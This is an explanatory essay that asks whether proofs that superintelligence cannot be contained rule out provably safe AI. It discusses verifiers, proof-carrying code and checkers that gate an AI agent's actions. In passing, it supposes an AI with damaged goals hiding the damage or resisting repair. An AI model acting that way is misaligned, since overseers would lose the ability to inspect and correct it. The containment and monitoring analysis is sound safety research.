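# Do proofs that AI cannot be controlled refute any real proposal for provably safe AI?

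## What exactly do the uncontrollability proofs show to be impossible?

Several papers use results from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer can solve at all, to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently advanced AI system. Other researchers want to build AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety, or of benefit to people. The two positions conflict only if someone in the second group promises the kind of guarantee that the theorems exclude. Three research programmes are the obvious candidates. One is the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that called itself the Singularity Institute until 2013. Another is the "provably beneficial" AI of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The most recent is "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals that Dalrymple and others named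 in a 2024 paper. In these proposals, an AI system comes with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a precise safety requirement, and a component that checks the system against both.

The most widely reported impossibility argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that is smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set it out in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and published a revised version with the same title, theorem and proof in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). The Max Planck Society's press release on the journal version is headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The headline does not follow from the much narrower claim further down the release, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

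### The halting problem

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer carries out on an input. The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any Turing machine, together with an input, and reproduces what that machine would do. Ordinary computers do much the same when they run software, except that their memory is limited. One program can therefore take another as input and try to determine what it will do.

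A decision procedure for a yes-or-no question is an algorithm that always stops and gives the correct answer for every case of the question. For example, we can decide whether a whole number above 1 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number except 1. The halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, has no decision procedure. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

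*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the common modern proof. Suppose that someone has written a program Halts(p, x) that always stops and correctly reports whether program p stops on input x. We could then use it to write a new program, q. When q receives a program p, it calls Halts(p, p) to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. Then q loops forever if p would stop, and stops if p would loop forever. When q is run on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction. Since q is easy to write once Halts exists, Halts cannot exist.

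Textbooks somewhat loosely credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve it in every case. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis coined the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove other questions undecidable, including whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. This "printing problem" is equivalent to the halting problem, and it is closer to the worry about AI because it concerns whether a program will ever do one particular thing.

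### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in a 1953 paper. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It covers properties such as squaring the input, giving the same answer on every input, or doing the same job as a given other program.

The theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether running it will ever delete a file, but not to questions about its text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which is easy to decide. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the answer may still be obvious for a particular program, such as one that prints a greeting and stops.

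### Formal verification, and checkers that are sound or complete

Formal verification is an alternative to testing in which programmers prove mathematically, before running a particular system, that it meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. The proof relies on a mathematical account of what the program's instructions mean. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows why this account matters with two nearly identical factorial programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. Asked for the factorial of 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number, while the OCaml program returns an unrelated 18-digit number, because whole numbers in OCaml have a fixed size and wrap around when they exceed it. Nobody could tell from the text which program is correct without knowing what "number" means in each language.

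A verifier takes a system and a specification and either certifies the system or refuses to. It is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system, and *complete* if it never refuses to certify a safe one. Either property alone is easy to get, since a verifier that refuses everything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) treats a test suite as a verifier that accepts a program when it passes every test. Such a verifier is unsound, since a program can pass all the tests and still go wrong on an input that nobody tried. The paper contrasts this with Verus, a tool that translates a program and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. Any program Verus accepts meets its specification, provided that Verus and the software beneath it have no faults. The tradeoff is that Verus is incomplete, because it rejects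 some correct programs until the programmer adds annotations to help with the proof.

Every general tool has that limitation. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* gives the most careful list of the properties that conflict. No method of program verification can be sound, complete, automatic (working without human help) and terminating (always producing a result) all at once, unless the program's memory is finite. A tool has to give up only one of the four, and its makers choose which.

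### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this machinery to an AI whose program is R and whose input D is the state of the world. They split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if FALSE. If Harm is impossible, so is Control as they define it.

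To show that Harm is impossible they take an arbitrary program T with an input I, and build a program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. The second function below is the halting tester that anyone with a perfect Harm could write:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()

Halts(T, I):
    return Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))
```

HarmHumans() stands for any explicit routine that harms people and takes a finite time. The first step of HaltHarm is harmless because a bare Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, and the second step happens only if the first one finishes. So HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T stops on I, and correctly judging whether HaltHarm is harmful also settles whether T stops. If Harm always stopped and always answered correctly, Halts would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such Harm exists. The argument doesn't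 require running HaltHarm, because Harm only has to inspect it.

The same proof works for behaviors that have nothing to do with harming humans. If HarmHumans() is replaced with "print the letter A", the proof shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will print an A, which is Turing's printing problem. If it is replaced with "return the square of the input", the result is a case of Rice's theorem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the same point and traces the core of the argument to Rice. Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, and give "harm humans" as an example of a property it covers.

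The proof does not depend on intelligence either. Alfonseca and colleagues bring in superintelligence afterwards, by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input ranges over everything a universal Turing machine could run, and that its language contains a harmful operation. They infer that containing a superintelligence is "incomputable". But a laptop with a programming language installed also meets the first condition, apart from its limited memory, and people use laptops without a general procedure for predicting what software will do. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge the parallel, observing that the world runs billions of programs without any formal guarantee of absolute safety, that people are still confident in them for practical purposes, and that computability theory cannot settle whether the same confidence would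 be justified for a superintelligence.

The paper states that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the execution of R, and its abstract concludes that strict containment requires simulations that are impossible. This goes beyond the proof, which doesn't use the claim and rules out every perfect harm-checker, whether or not it simulates anything. Narrower tasks often don't require simulation. For example, a reader can tell from its text that a program without loops or calls to other code will stop.

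### The standard that the proof refutes

Written out with its quantifiers, the claim that the theorem shows to be false is this:

> There is a single procedure that, for every program and every input, always stops and correctly determines whether running the program on that input will do harm.

If any one clause is dropped, the proof no longer reaches a contradiction, though in some cases what remains is of little use, and in one case a new proof can re-establish the impossibility.

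According to the sentence, a single procedure works for all cases. If the order is reversed, so that each program and input can have its own procedure, the claim is trivially true, because either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right answer. The reversed order is useful when it means finding a separate argument for each system, with people supplying ideas where the automatic tool gets stuck. Engineers verify particular programs this way, and the annotations that Verus needs are a small example.

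The proofs rule out a single method that works for every program, but a finite collection of programs can always be settled in principle, and sometimes in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that do the most work before they stop. In 2021 they reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved: everyone believed that these ran forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and determined whether each one halts, with a proof checked by the Coq proof assistant. The longest run before halting is 47,176,870 steps, which matches the 1989 record. This doesn't contradict the theorem. As the 2021 paper explains, undecidability here means that the method has to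 grow without limit as the machines grow, and any single size may still be settled.

However, checking just one system does not avoid the proof if that system will run any code it receives and then act on the result. HaltHarm is itself one fixed program, and only its input varies in the proof. Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem for a single universal machine is as hard as the halting problem for all machines. To avoid the proof, a proposal has to exclude programs that run and act on arbitrary code, or else restrict their inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues deny that such a restriction could work for superintelligence, arguing that problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change call for unrestricted programs with the state of the world as input. The theorem does not support this judgement about which machines would be useful.

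The proofs require a decision procedure to cover every input and place no limit on how long the program runs. Whether a program will do harm within its first million steps on a given input is decidable, because one can simulate those steps in isolation and check. Finite memory also makes the question decidable. A machine with a fixed input and a fixed amount of memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever, so watching it for long enough always settles the question. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so although this method applies in theory to every real computer, by itself it helps with almost none of them.

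**Always stops.** A procedure that simulates R on D and reports "harmful" when it reaches the harmful operation never gives a wrong answer, but it gives no answer about a harmless program that runs forever. That makes it of little use to someone waiting to switch on a machine.

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always correct. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues add a concession that is absent from the preprint. Researchers have made progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, so in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. This is a large concession, because few engineers expect an error rate of zero from anything. It is also more pessimistic than the theorem requires. The proof allows a checker that never misses a danger and errs only by raising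 false alarms. It also allows one that makes no errors, if the checker may sometimes decline to answer.

The theorem rules out a harm-checker that always stops, is never wrong, and answers only yes or no. If the checker can also return "don't know", it can always stop and never be wrong, for example by returning "don't know" every time. Better checkers return it less often, but the theorem limits how far they can improve. If a checker that always stops and is never wrong returned "don't know" for only finitely many pairs of program and input, someone could add a table of the correct answers for those pairs and have a perfect harm-checker, which is impossible. So any such checker must return "don't know" for infinitely many pairs. The theorem does not determine which pairs those are, or whether anyone would want to run the programs.

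This third answer, "don't know", also changes what containment means. Alfonseca and colleagues define control as allowing a program to run *if and only if* it is harmless. The "only if" half is the safety requirement, and a sound checker meets it. The "if" half requires completeness, meaning that no harmless program is ever blocked. The contradiction depends on both halves. A gate that treats "don't know" as a reason to refuse blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones. Whether it is worth having depends on how many harmless programs it blocks, and only experience with actual checkers and programs can settle that.

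Software verification has long let tools leave cases undecided. The *Call for Participation* for SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, allows three outcomes: TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN, which also covers crashes and timeouts. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which the organisers ran verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. One of the six properties checked was termination, the subject of the halting problem. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. A correct proof that a program meets its specification earned 2 points, and a wrong one lost 32. A correctly found violation earned 1 point, and a false alarm lost 16. An unanswered task scored 0. One wrong proof therefore cancels sixteen correct ones, so a tool that cannot settle a case does better to leave it open than to guess.

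### Five questions about a guarantee

Two people can both promise "provable safety" and mean very different things, because each clause of the refuted standard can vary independently. Whether a theorem such as that of Alfonseca and colleagues applies to a promise depends on which systems the guarantee covers, which inputs it covers and for how long, how certain it is, what description of the world it assumes, and whether the checker may decline to answer.

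The questions about certainty and the world come from the theory of verification and have no counterpart in the definition of the halting problem. *Sciduction*, a 2012 paper on methods of proving systems correct, defines a verification problem as a system, an environment and a specification. A sound verifier returns YES only if the system *together with its environment* meets the specification. The paper also allows for verifiers that are sound only with high probability. Here are the five answers for the standard that the theorem refutes, beside those for a typical entrant in the software competition.

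| Question | The refuted standard | A competition verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Every program | One C program at a time |
| Which inputs, and for how long? | Every input, without limit | Every path that the program can take |
| How certain? | Never wrong | A claim of proof, with heavy penalties for a wrong one |
| What description of the world? | A perfect definition of harm | The rules of the C language and one precise property |
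| May the checker decline? | No | Yes |

In the row on the world, the refuted standard makes the checker's task easier than it would be in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody has already written perfectly reliable strategies for preventing harm in a precise programming language, and their proof represents harm by a single labelled routine. The impossibility holds even under these assumptions. But real harm has no label, so a checker for a real AI system would depend on someone's description of what counts as harm and how the system's outputs cause it. Computability theory cannot establish whether that description is accurate. Even descriptions of ordinary software are shaky. Beyer and Strejček call a clear formal semantics, an exact account of what each instruction does, "painfully missing" for C and Java. A guarantee may therefore lie well outside the theorem on the other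 four questions and still fail because the world does not behave as described.

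## If no program can check all programs, how can one program be proved safe?

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that has to handle every program. Engineers don't need such a checker, because they can choose to write a program that they are able to prove safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) makes this point with an analogy in its 2021 reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, people have proved things about particular programs, including some as large as an operating-system kernel.

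The analogy shows that some programs have safety proofs, but not that every safe program has one. Suppose that, in some fixed system of logical rules that proves only true statements, every program that never deletes a file had a proof of this fact. We could then take any program and alternate between running it one step further to see whether it deletes a file and checking the next entry in a list of all possible proofs. Eventually we would find either a deletion or a proof. This method would always tell us whether a program ever deletes a file, but no program can do this in every case. So in any such system, some safe programs have no proof.

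An engineer who cannot prove a program safe can write a different one for the same job. CSER points out that programmers can write code to be transparent and easy to verify, an approach called design for verification. *P³* (2026), which is about AI agents that write programs together with their proofs, argues that the program largely determines what its proof must look like. An agent that settles on a program before working on the proof can end up searching for awkward extra lemmas, or discarding both the program and its partial proof.

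### AI systems that run code

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, so proving the machine safe would require proving every program safe. CSER answers that an AI "could be in principle engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines", since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

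The comparison with humans doesn't help much, because nobody can prove that a particular person will never do harm. The engineering point is stronger, since nothing in the theorem implies that a capable system must run whatever code it receives.

However, many current AI systems do run such code. A coding assistant writes and runs programs at a user's request, and it can also run a program that the user pastes in. If nothing restricts the code, the assistant is like HaltHarm, which runs any program T it receives, and the impossibility proof applies to it. Giving a program the ability to run other people's code is enough to make its outcome unpredictable in principle, and web browsers have had that ability for decades. CSER's claim that such programs take deliberate effort to write is therefore less true than it sounds.

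The developers could remove the ability to run code, but that would make the assistant much less useful. They could instead place a checker between the assistant and the computer, so that code runs only if the checker accepts it. The assistant would then no longer run arbitrary programs.

### A checker for a small language

A small programming language might have arithmetic, IF statements and two kinds of loop. A WHILE loop repeats as long as some condition holds, and a REPEAT loop repeats a fixed number of times written in the program. Programs can call built-in functions but cannot define new ones or change their own text. One built-in function, delete_files(), is forbidden. The others always stop and never delete anything.

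We want to run only programs that always stop and never delete files. Both are properties of behaviour, so no decision procedure covers them for all programs in a general-purpose language. But our checker only reads the text. It accepts a program if every loop is a REPEAT loop and the name delete_files appears nowhere. Here are four programs for it to check:

```
SUM:        total = 0
            i = 0
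            repeat 100 times:
                i = i + 1
                total = total + i
            print(total)

WIPE:       print("Tidying up")
            delete_files()

HAILSTONE:  n = 27
            while n > 1:
                if n is even:  n = n / 2
                else:          n = 3 * n + 1
            print(n)

DEAD:       if 1 > 2:
                delete_files()
            print("Done")
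```

| Program | Safe? | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | Yes: it prints 5050 and stops | Accept |
| WIPE | No: it deletes files | Reject |
| HAILSTONE | Yes: it stops after 111 passes | Reject, because of the WHILE loop |
| DEAD | Yes: it never reaches the deletion | Reject, because the forbidden name appears |

The checker is sound. A REPEAT loop stops if its body stops, so we can start from the innermost loops and work outwards to prove that the whole program stops. A program that never mentions delete_files cannot call it. But the checker is not complete, as HAILSTONE and DEAD show.

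The programmer can get the checker to accept HAILSTONE by replacing the WHILE loop with one that repeats 200 times and does nothing once n has reached 1. The new program prints the same answer because 200 passes are enough when n starts at 27. This is a small example of design for verification. If the user supplied n, the programmer would have to pick a limit and decide what the program should do if it reached the limit without an answer.

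A better checker could work out that 1 is not greater than 2 and accept DEAD. But the condition could be any calculation, including one that runs an arbitrary program first, so even a better checker will always fail to accept some safe programs. If HarmHumans is the forbidden function, our checker rejects HaltHarm because that name appears in HaltHarm's text. It does this whether or not T stops, so nobody can use the checker to solve the halting problem.

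A guarantee that a program will stop is weak on its own. Ten nested REPEAT loops of a thousand passes each make 10^30 passes, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion passes per second. A practical checker therefore also has to limit how long programs can run. Some researchers similarly propose restricting AI by building only machines that always halt.

### Type systems and abstract interpretation

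Many programmers already use a sound but incomplete checker in the form of a type system. It sorts values into kinds, such as numbers and text, and rejects programs that might apply an operation to the wrong kind of value. According to course notes from the University of Washington, no type system can reject *only* the programs that would perform such an operation, at least not in finite time. OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog*, a collection of computer science teaching materials, gives the example "if <complex test> then 5 else <type error>". If the test is always true, the program never reaches the error, but a type checker rejects it anyway because it doesn't run the test.

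Abstract interpretation extends the same idea to more detailed properties, such as the range of values a variable can take. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* starts from the set of all possible executions of a program. In general no algorithm can compute this set exactly, so the analysis computes a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the program is safe. If it does, the program may be unsafe, or the unsafe state may lie in the part that the simplification added. The method can therefore produce false alarms but never misses a danger. Cousot (2014) compares it with other methods in a lecture: deductive proof puts the burden on the user, model checking (which explores a system's possible states) scales badly, and unsound bug-finders give no guarantee.

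Linux relies on a checker of this kind. Its eBPF system lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Before such a program runs, the eBPF verifier must establish that it will stop and will use memory safely. The program can call only functions on a list of permitted ones, which the Linux Programmer's Manual's *BPF-HELPERS(7)* page describes as a "white-list". This is more cautious than our small checker's list of forbidden functions, because forgetting to list a function causes an unnecessary rejection rather than a security hole.

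The eBPF verifier's treatment of loops shows how its developers have balanced safety against usefulness. Corbet (2021), in *A different approach to BPF loops*, explains that the verifier originally rejected every program with a loop. Since 2019 it has accepted a loop if it can establish, by simulating the passes, that the loop will stop within the permitted number of instructions. The limit is one million inspected instructions, a count that grows with the number of branches as well as the length of the program (eBPF Docs, *Verifier*). As a result, the verifier still rejects some programs that are correct and safe. Corbet describes a proposal for a built-in function, bpf_loop(), which runs a piece of code a stated number of times. Because the kernel controls the loop, the verifier doesn't need to simulate every pass. The change cut the time to check one program from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15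 seconds.

To check memory safety, the verifier keeps a range of possible values for each number. For example, if a number lies between 10 and 30 and the program asks whether it exceeds 20, the verifier examines one case with the range 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. The weakness of this method is that it mostly treats each number separately. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that stores two pieces of data in an 800-byte block of memory. The first piece takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u* and can use the remaining 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends at or before

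*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

The program is safe for every value of *u*. But the verifier records only that the starting position and the length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the ranges to get an end position between 0 and 1600, so it rejects the program.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed a method in which the checker doesn't have to find the safety argument itself. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* applies it to the problem that eBPF addresses, which is how a kernel can safely run untrusted code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the method in detail.

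The person who will run the code (the consumer) first publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the permitted operations, the conditions under which each is allowed, and the conditions that must hold when the code starts and finishes. The code's author (the producer) then writes the program and a proof, called the certificate, that it obeys the policy. The consumer's computer checks the certificate and runs the program only if the proof is valid. After that, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

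Necula's main example is a short routine in machine-level code that adds up the numbers in a list. The producer attaches an invariant to the loop, which is a statement that must be true at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is that one memory slot in the processor points to a properly formed list and another contains a whole number. A simple algorithm uses the code and the invariant to compute a logical formula called the verification condition. The formula states that the invariant is true when the loop begins, that each pass keeps it true, and that the final result is a whole number. If the formula has a proof, the code is safe under the policy.

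The consumer's computer works out the formula again from the code it received, so a dishonest producer can't pass the check with a valid proof about some other program. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the code received obeys the policy, although it may no longer add up the list correctly.

Proof-carrying code avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem by having the checker verify a proof that a program is safe. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, but a computer can decide whether a text is a valid safety proof for a given program by checking each step against the rules. Finding the proof may still be very hard, though the producer can use any method, including trial and error. The checker will still reject some safe programs because no proof exists or nobody has found one.

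Researchers have recently added certificates to the Linux verifier. When its own analysis fails, the verifier produces a formula for the condition that the program reaches the doubtful operation and that the operation is unsafe. A separate program, which the kernel does not trust, then tries to prove that this formula is contradictory. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the central one is the equation above. Cai and colleagues report that two systems of this kind have made the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

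The guarantee now depends on the proof checker being correct. Cai and colleagues examined a checker of about 5,000 lines of C from one of these systems and found 13 bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and for some proof steps it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. They showed that an attacker could forge a certificate for an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory. That proof still relies on the part of the verifier that writes the formula, on mathematical descriptions of the C language and the kernel's functions, and on the compiler.

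### Checking what an AI wants to run

A coding assistant meets CSER's condition again if it can run code only after a sound checker has accepted the code. Suppose a user asks the assistant to run HaltHarm on some program T. The checker requires a proof that the harmful operation will never happen, and without one the code doesn't run. Even a program that interprets other programs is safe to run if it has been accepted with a proof that covers every input it might receive.

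Several recent proposals apply this to the actions of AI agents. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued more broadly for requiring the outputs of powerful AI to come with proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a language model proposes an action, and a small program checks that certain conditions hold before and after it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a proof for each action and isolates the agent from everything else. Nobody has to verify the agent, so the guarantee is meant to hold even if an attacker takes control of it. The paper contrasts this with software that decides by itself whether each action is allowed, which can only enforce rules simple enough to decide on the spot. A proof checker can enforce any rule that people can state precisely, if someone supplies the proofs.

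This weakens Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that problems like epidemics call for unrestricted programs. A checker of this kind restricts only the actions, so the AI that devises them can be any program, just as Necula's producer can be anyone. The impossibility proof itself assumes that computation does no harm while isolated from the outside world.

Their remaining objection is practical. The actions needed to stop an epidemic may be ones that nobody can prove safe. This may well be true, and CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle. The guarantee also covers only what is checked, so it doesn't cover code that reaches the computer by another route, or harm that follows when a person acts on the assistant's advice.

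### The cost of rejecting safe systems

A sound checker rejects some useful systems that are safe. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the records of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made because eBPF's verifier rejected a safe program.

The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 cases developers rewrote their code so the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could handle. One tool for speeding up data retrieval needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to divide it into seven. These figures don't measure the share of safe programs that the verifier rejects, and they leave out projects that developers abandoned.

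Rejections can also be hard to understand. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a correct program of a few lines that reads a number and adds one to it. If it is compiled without optimisation, the verifier rejects it for an invalid memory access. The error message identifies the instruction where checking stopped, but not the earlier one where the verifier lost the information it needed. Kernel developers can rewrite their programs until the verifier accepts them. This is much harder for a neural network, because training determines its contents and nobody writes them line by line. That is one reason to check an AI's actions instead of the AI itself.

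Another way to reduce the burden is to monitor programs while they run. Jia and colleagues built Rex, a system in which developers write kernel programs in the safe part of the Rust language. A timer stops any program that runs too long, so Rex doesn't need to predict whether a program will stop. Rust's type system still rejects some safe programs, but its error messages refer to the language developers are writing in.

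Monitoring would even be enough to prevent harm in the simplified world of the impossibility proof, where harm is a single labelled operation. A monitor could run HaltHarm on any T and block the call to HarmHumans if the program reached it. But real harm has no such label, and interrupting a program can also cause damage. Rex needs special code to release the resources that a stopped program was using, and an AI agent interrupted during a bank transfer or a chemical process might leave a mess that is much harder to clean up.

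## What did the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to prove?

The Linux verifier checks programs that people have written, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, hoped that an AI could check its own next version. He expected a sufficiently capable AI to rewrite its code many times, becoming more intelligent as it went, until its designers could no longer follow what it was doing. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way through all the rewriting. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues would rule out this plan if it needed a procedure that judges every possible program correctly.

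### Statements about proof, 2005 to 2013

Critics often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that he could not find an example of Yudkowsky using that phrase. A reader later sent him some passages that came close, and he added them to the essay in October 2014.

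In October 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining what he meant, and of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". That December, he described how programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence would build a mind that could change itself precisely, through "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He could see no other way to hit a target as small as Friendly AI.

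Yudkowsky gave his clearest explanation earlier, in a mailing-list message of September 2005. He compared the AI's task to checking the design of a computer chip. No known algorithm could prove a chip design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but people can choose the intermediate steps, called lemmas, and a machine can then verify the complete proof. He did not claim that such a proof is certain, since its axioms might contradict each other. But if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. He hoped that "provably correct rewrites" would become manageable once an AI could reason at least as well as a human mathematician.

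This is close to Necula's proof-carrying code, with the AI both supplying the proof and checking it. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the AI would look for a proof about one rewrite at a time and would not need to judge programs it was not considering. Some harmless rewrites would have no proof, so the AI could not adopt them.

Muehlhauser distinguishes proofs about an AI's internal structure from proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. For example, a mathematician can try to prove from the code alone that a new version of an AI ranks possible outcomes in the same order as the old version. Whether the new version will ever cause a famine also depends on crops, weather and governments. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about internal structure, which would give people more confidence in the AI than they could otherwise have.

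He also denied that any proof could give a 100% guarantee, because the specification might leave out something that matters and the proof itself might contain a mistake. Both have happened in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by splitting a very large number into its factors, which people believe is extremely hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. Rabin's proof was sound, but it didn't account for attackers who could do this. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of a key theorem. Two years later Hwang and colleagues were able to break the scheme because the proof contained an unnoticed error.

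Muehlhauser expected a specification of friendliness to be much harder to write than one for encryption, because it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". According to his summary of MIRI's position, "If we prove it correct, it might work", but without a proof it definitely would not. The first claim is modest, but the second makes proof necessary for success, which needs an argument.

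### Why small risks add up

Yudkowsky made the argument in a reply to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critical post written when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. The post suggested that others might build AI systems by trial and error and make them safe with several imperfect precautions. It added that MIRI's eventual proof of friendliness "may simply be wrong", since Yudkowsky himself held that people should treat even mathematical claims as uncertain.

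Yudkowsky answered that he was not after perfect safety. He was worried about an AI that modifies itself a billion times with a small, independent chance of damaging its goals each time. If the chance of failure per rewrite is *p*, and the AI makes *n* rewrites, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to 1 − e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

For a billion rewrites this gives:

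| Chance of failure per rewrite | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | About 63% |
| 1 in ten billion | About 10% |
| 1 in a trillion | About 0.1% |

So a method that looks extremely safe for one rewrite can be nearly certain to fail over a billion of them. Testing can't practically rule this out, because an engineer would need about three trillion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below one in a trillion. Yudkowsky considered statistical tests, such as scoring a program's average performance on a set of problems, unsuitable for any rewrite that might be catastrophic.

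A proof helps because most of the remaining risk is common to all the rewrites. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the program that checks proofs are faulty, and that otherwise every accepted rewrite is good. Then the chance of failure is at most 1%, whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or a billion times. The proof may well be wrong, as some object, but the chance of that does not grow with every rewrite. Yudkowsky thought the approach was feasible because the rewriting happens, at least at first, inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment.

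The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish that proof is the only solution. An AI might rewrite itself a thousand times rather than a billion. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each rewrite, because every version was a better engineer than the last, the total risk would never exceed 2%. The calculation also assumes that nobody can undo a failure. That is fair if an AI with damaged goals would hide the damage or resist repair, but not if the AI is weaker and people can still inspect and correct it. Yudkowsky wrote only that he had not yet found a way around the requirements his analysis imposed, and did not claim to have ruled out every alternative.

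The argument depends on the failures being independent. A single misunderstanding of human values could do as much harm as a billion small errors. If the AI's original goals contained that misunderstanding, a proof that every rewrite preserves those goals would guarantee that the misunderstanding is preserved too.

### Legg's impossibility argument

In 2006, long before Alfonseca and colleagues, Shane Legg argued that this programme's goal was impossible. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, called his argument "Unprovability of Friendly AI" and sketched a proof. It drew on the same ideas as a theorem about prediction that he published that year.

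That theorem, in Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), is about programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every predictor fails to learn some sequence, and we can generate one by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. The program that does this is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. Powerful predictors must therefore be complicated. A predictor that learns every sequence that programs of up to a million characters can generate must itself be roughly a million characters long, because a much shorter one would fail on the sequence made from the opposites of its guesses.

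Suppose a formal system that proves only true statements contained a proof that a particular predictor can learn every sequence that a program of up to a billion characters can generate. We could write a short program that checks all possible proofs in order until it finds one like this, then runs the predictor that the proof is about. This short program would predict as well as the long predictor, but we have just seen that no short program can. So the system contains no such proof, although predictors this powerful exist. Legg concludes in his abstract that Gödel's incompleteness results limit the power of mathematics to analyse prediction algorithms, "and indeed intelligent systems in general".

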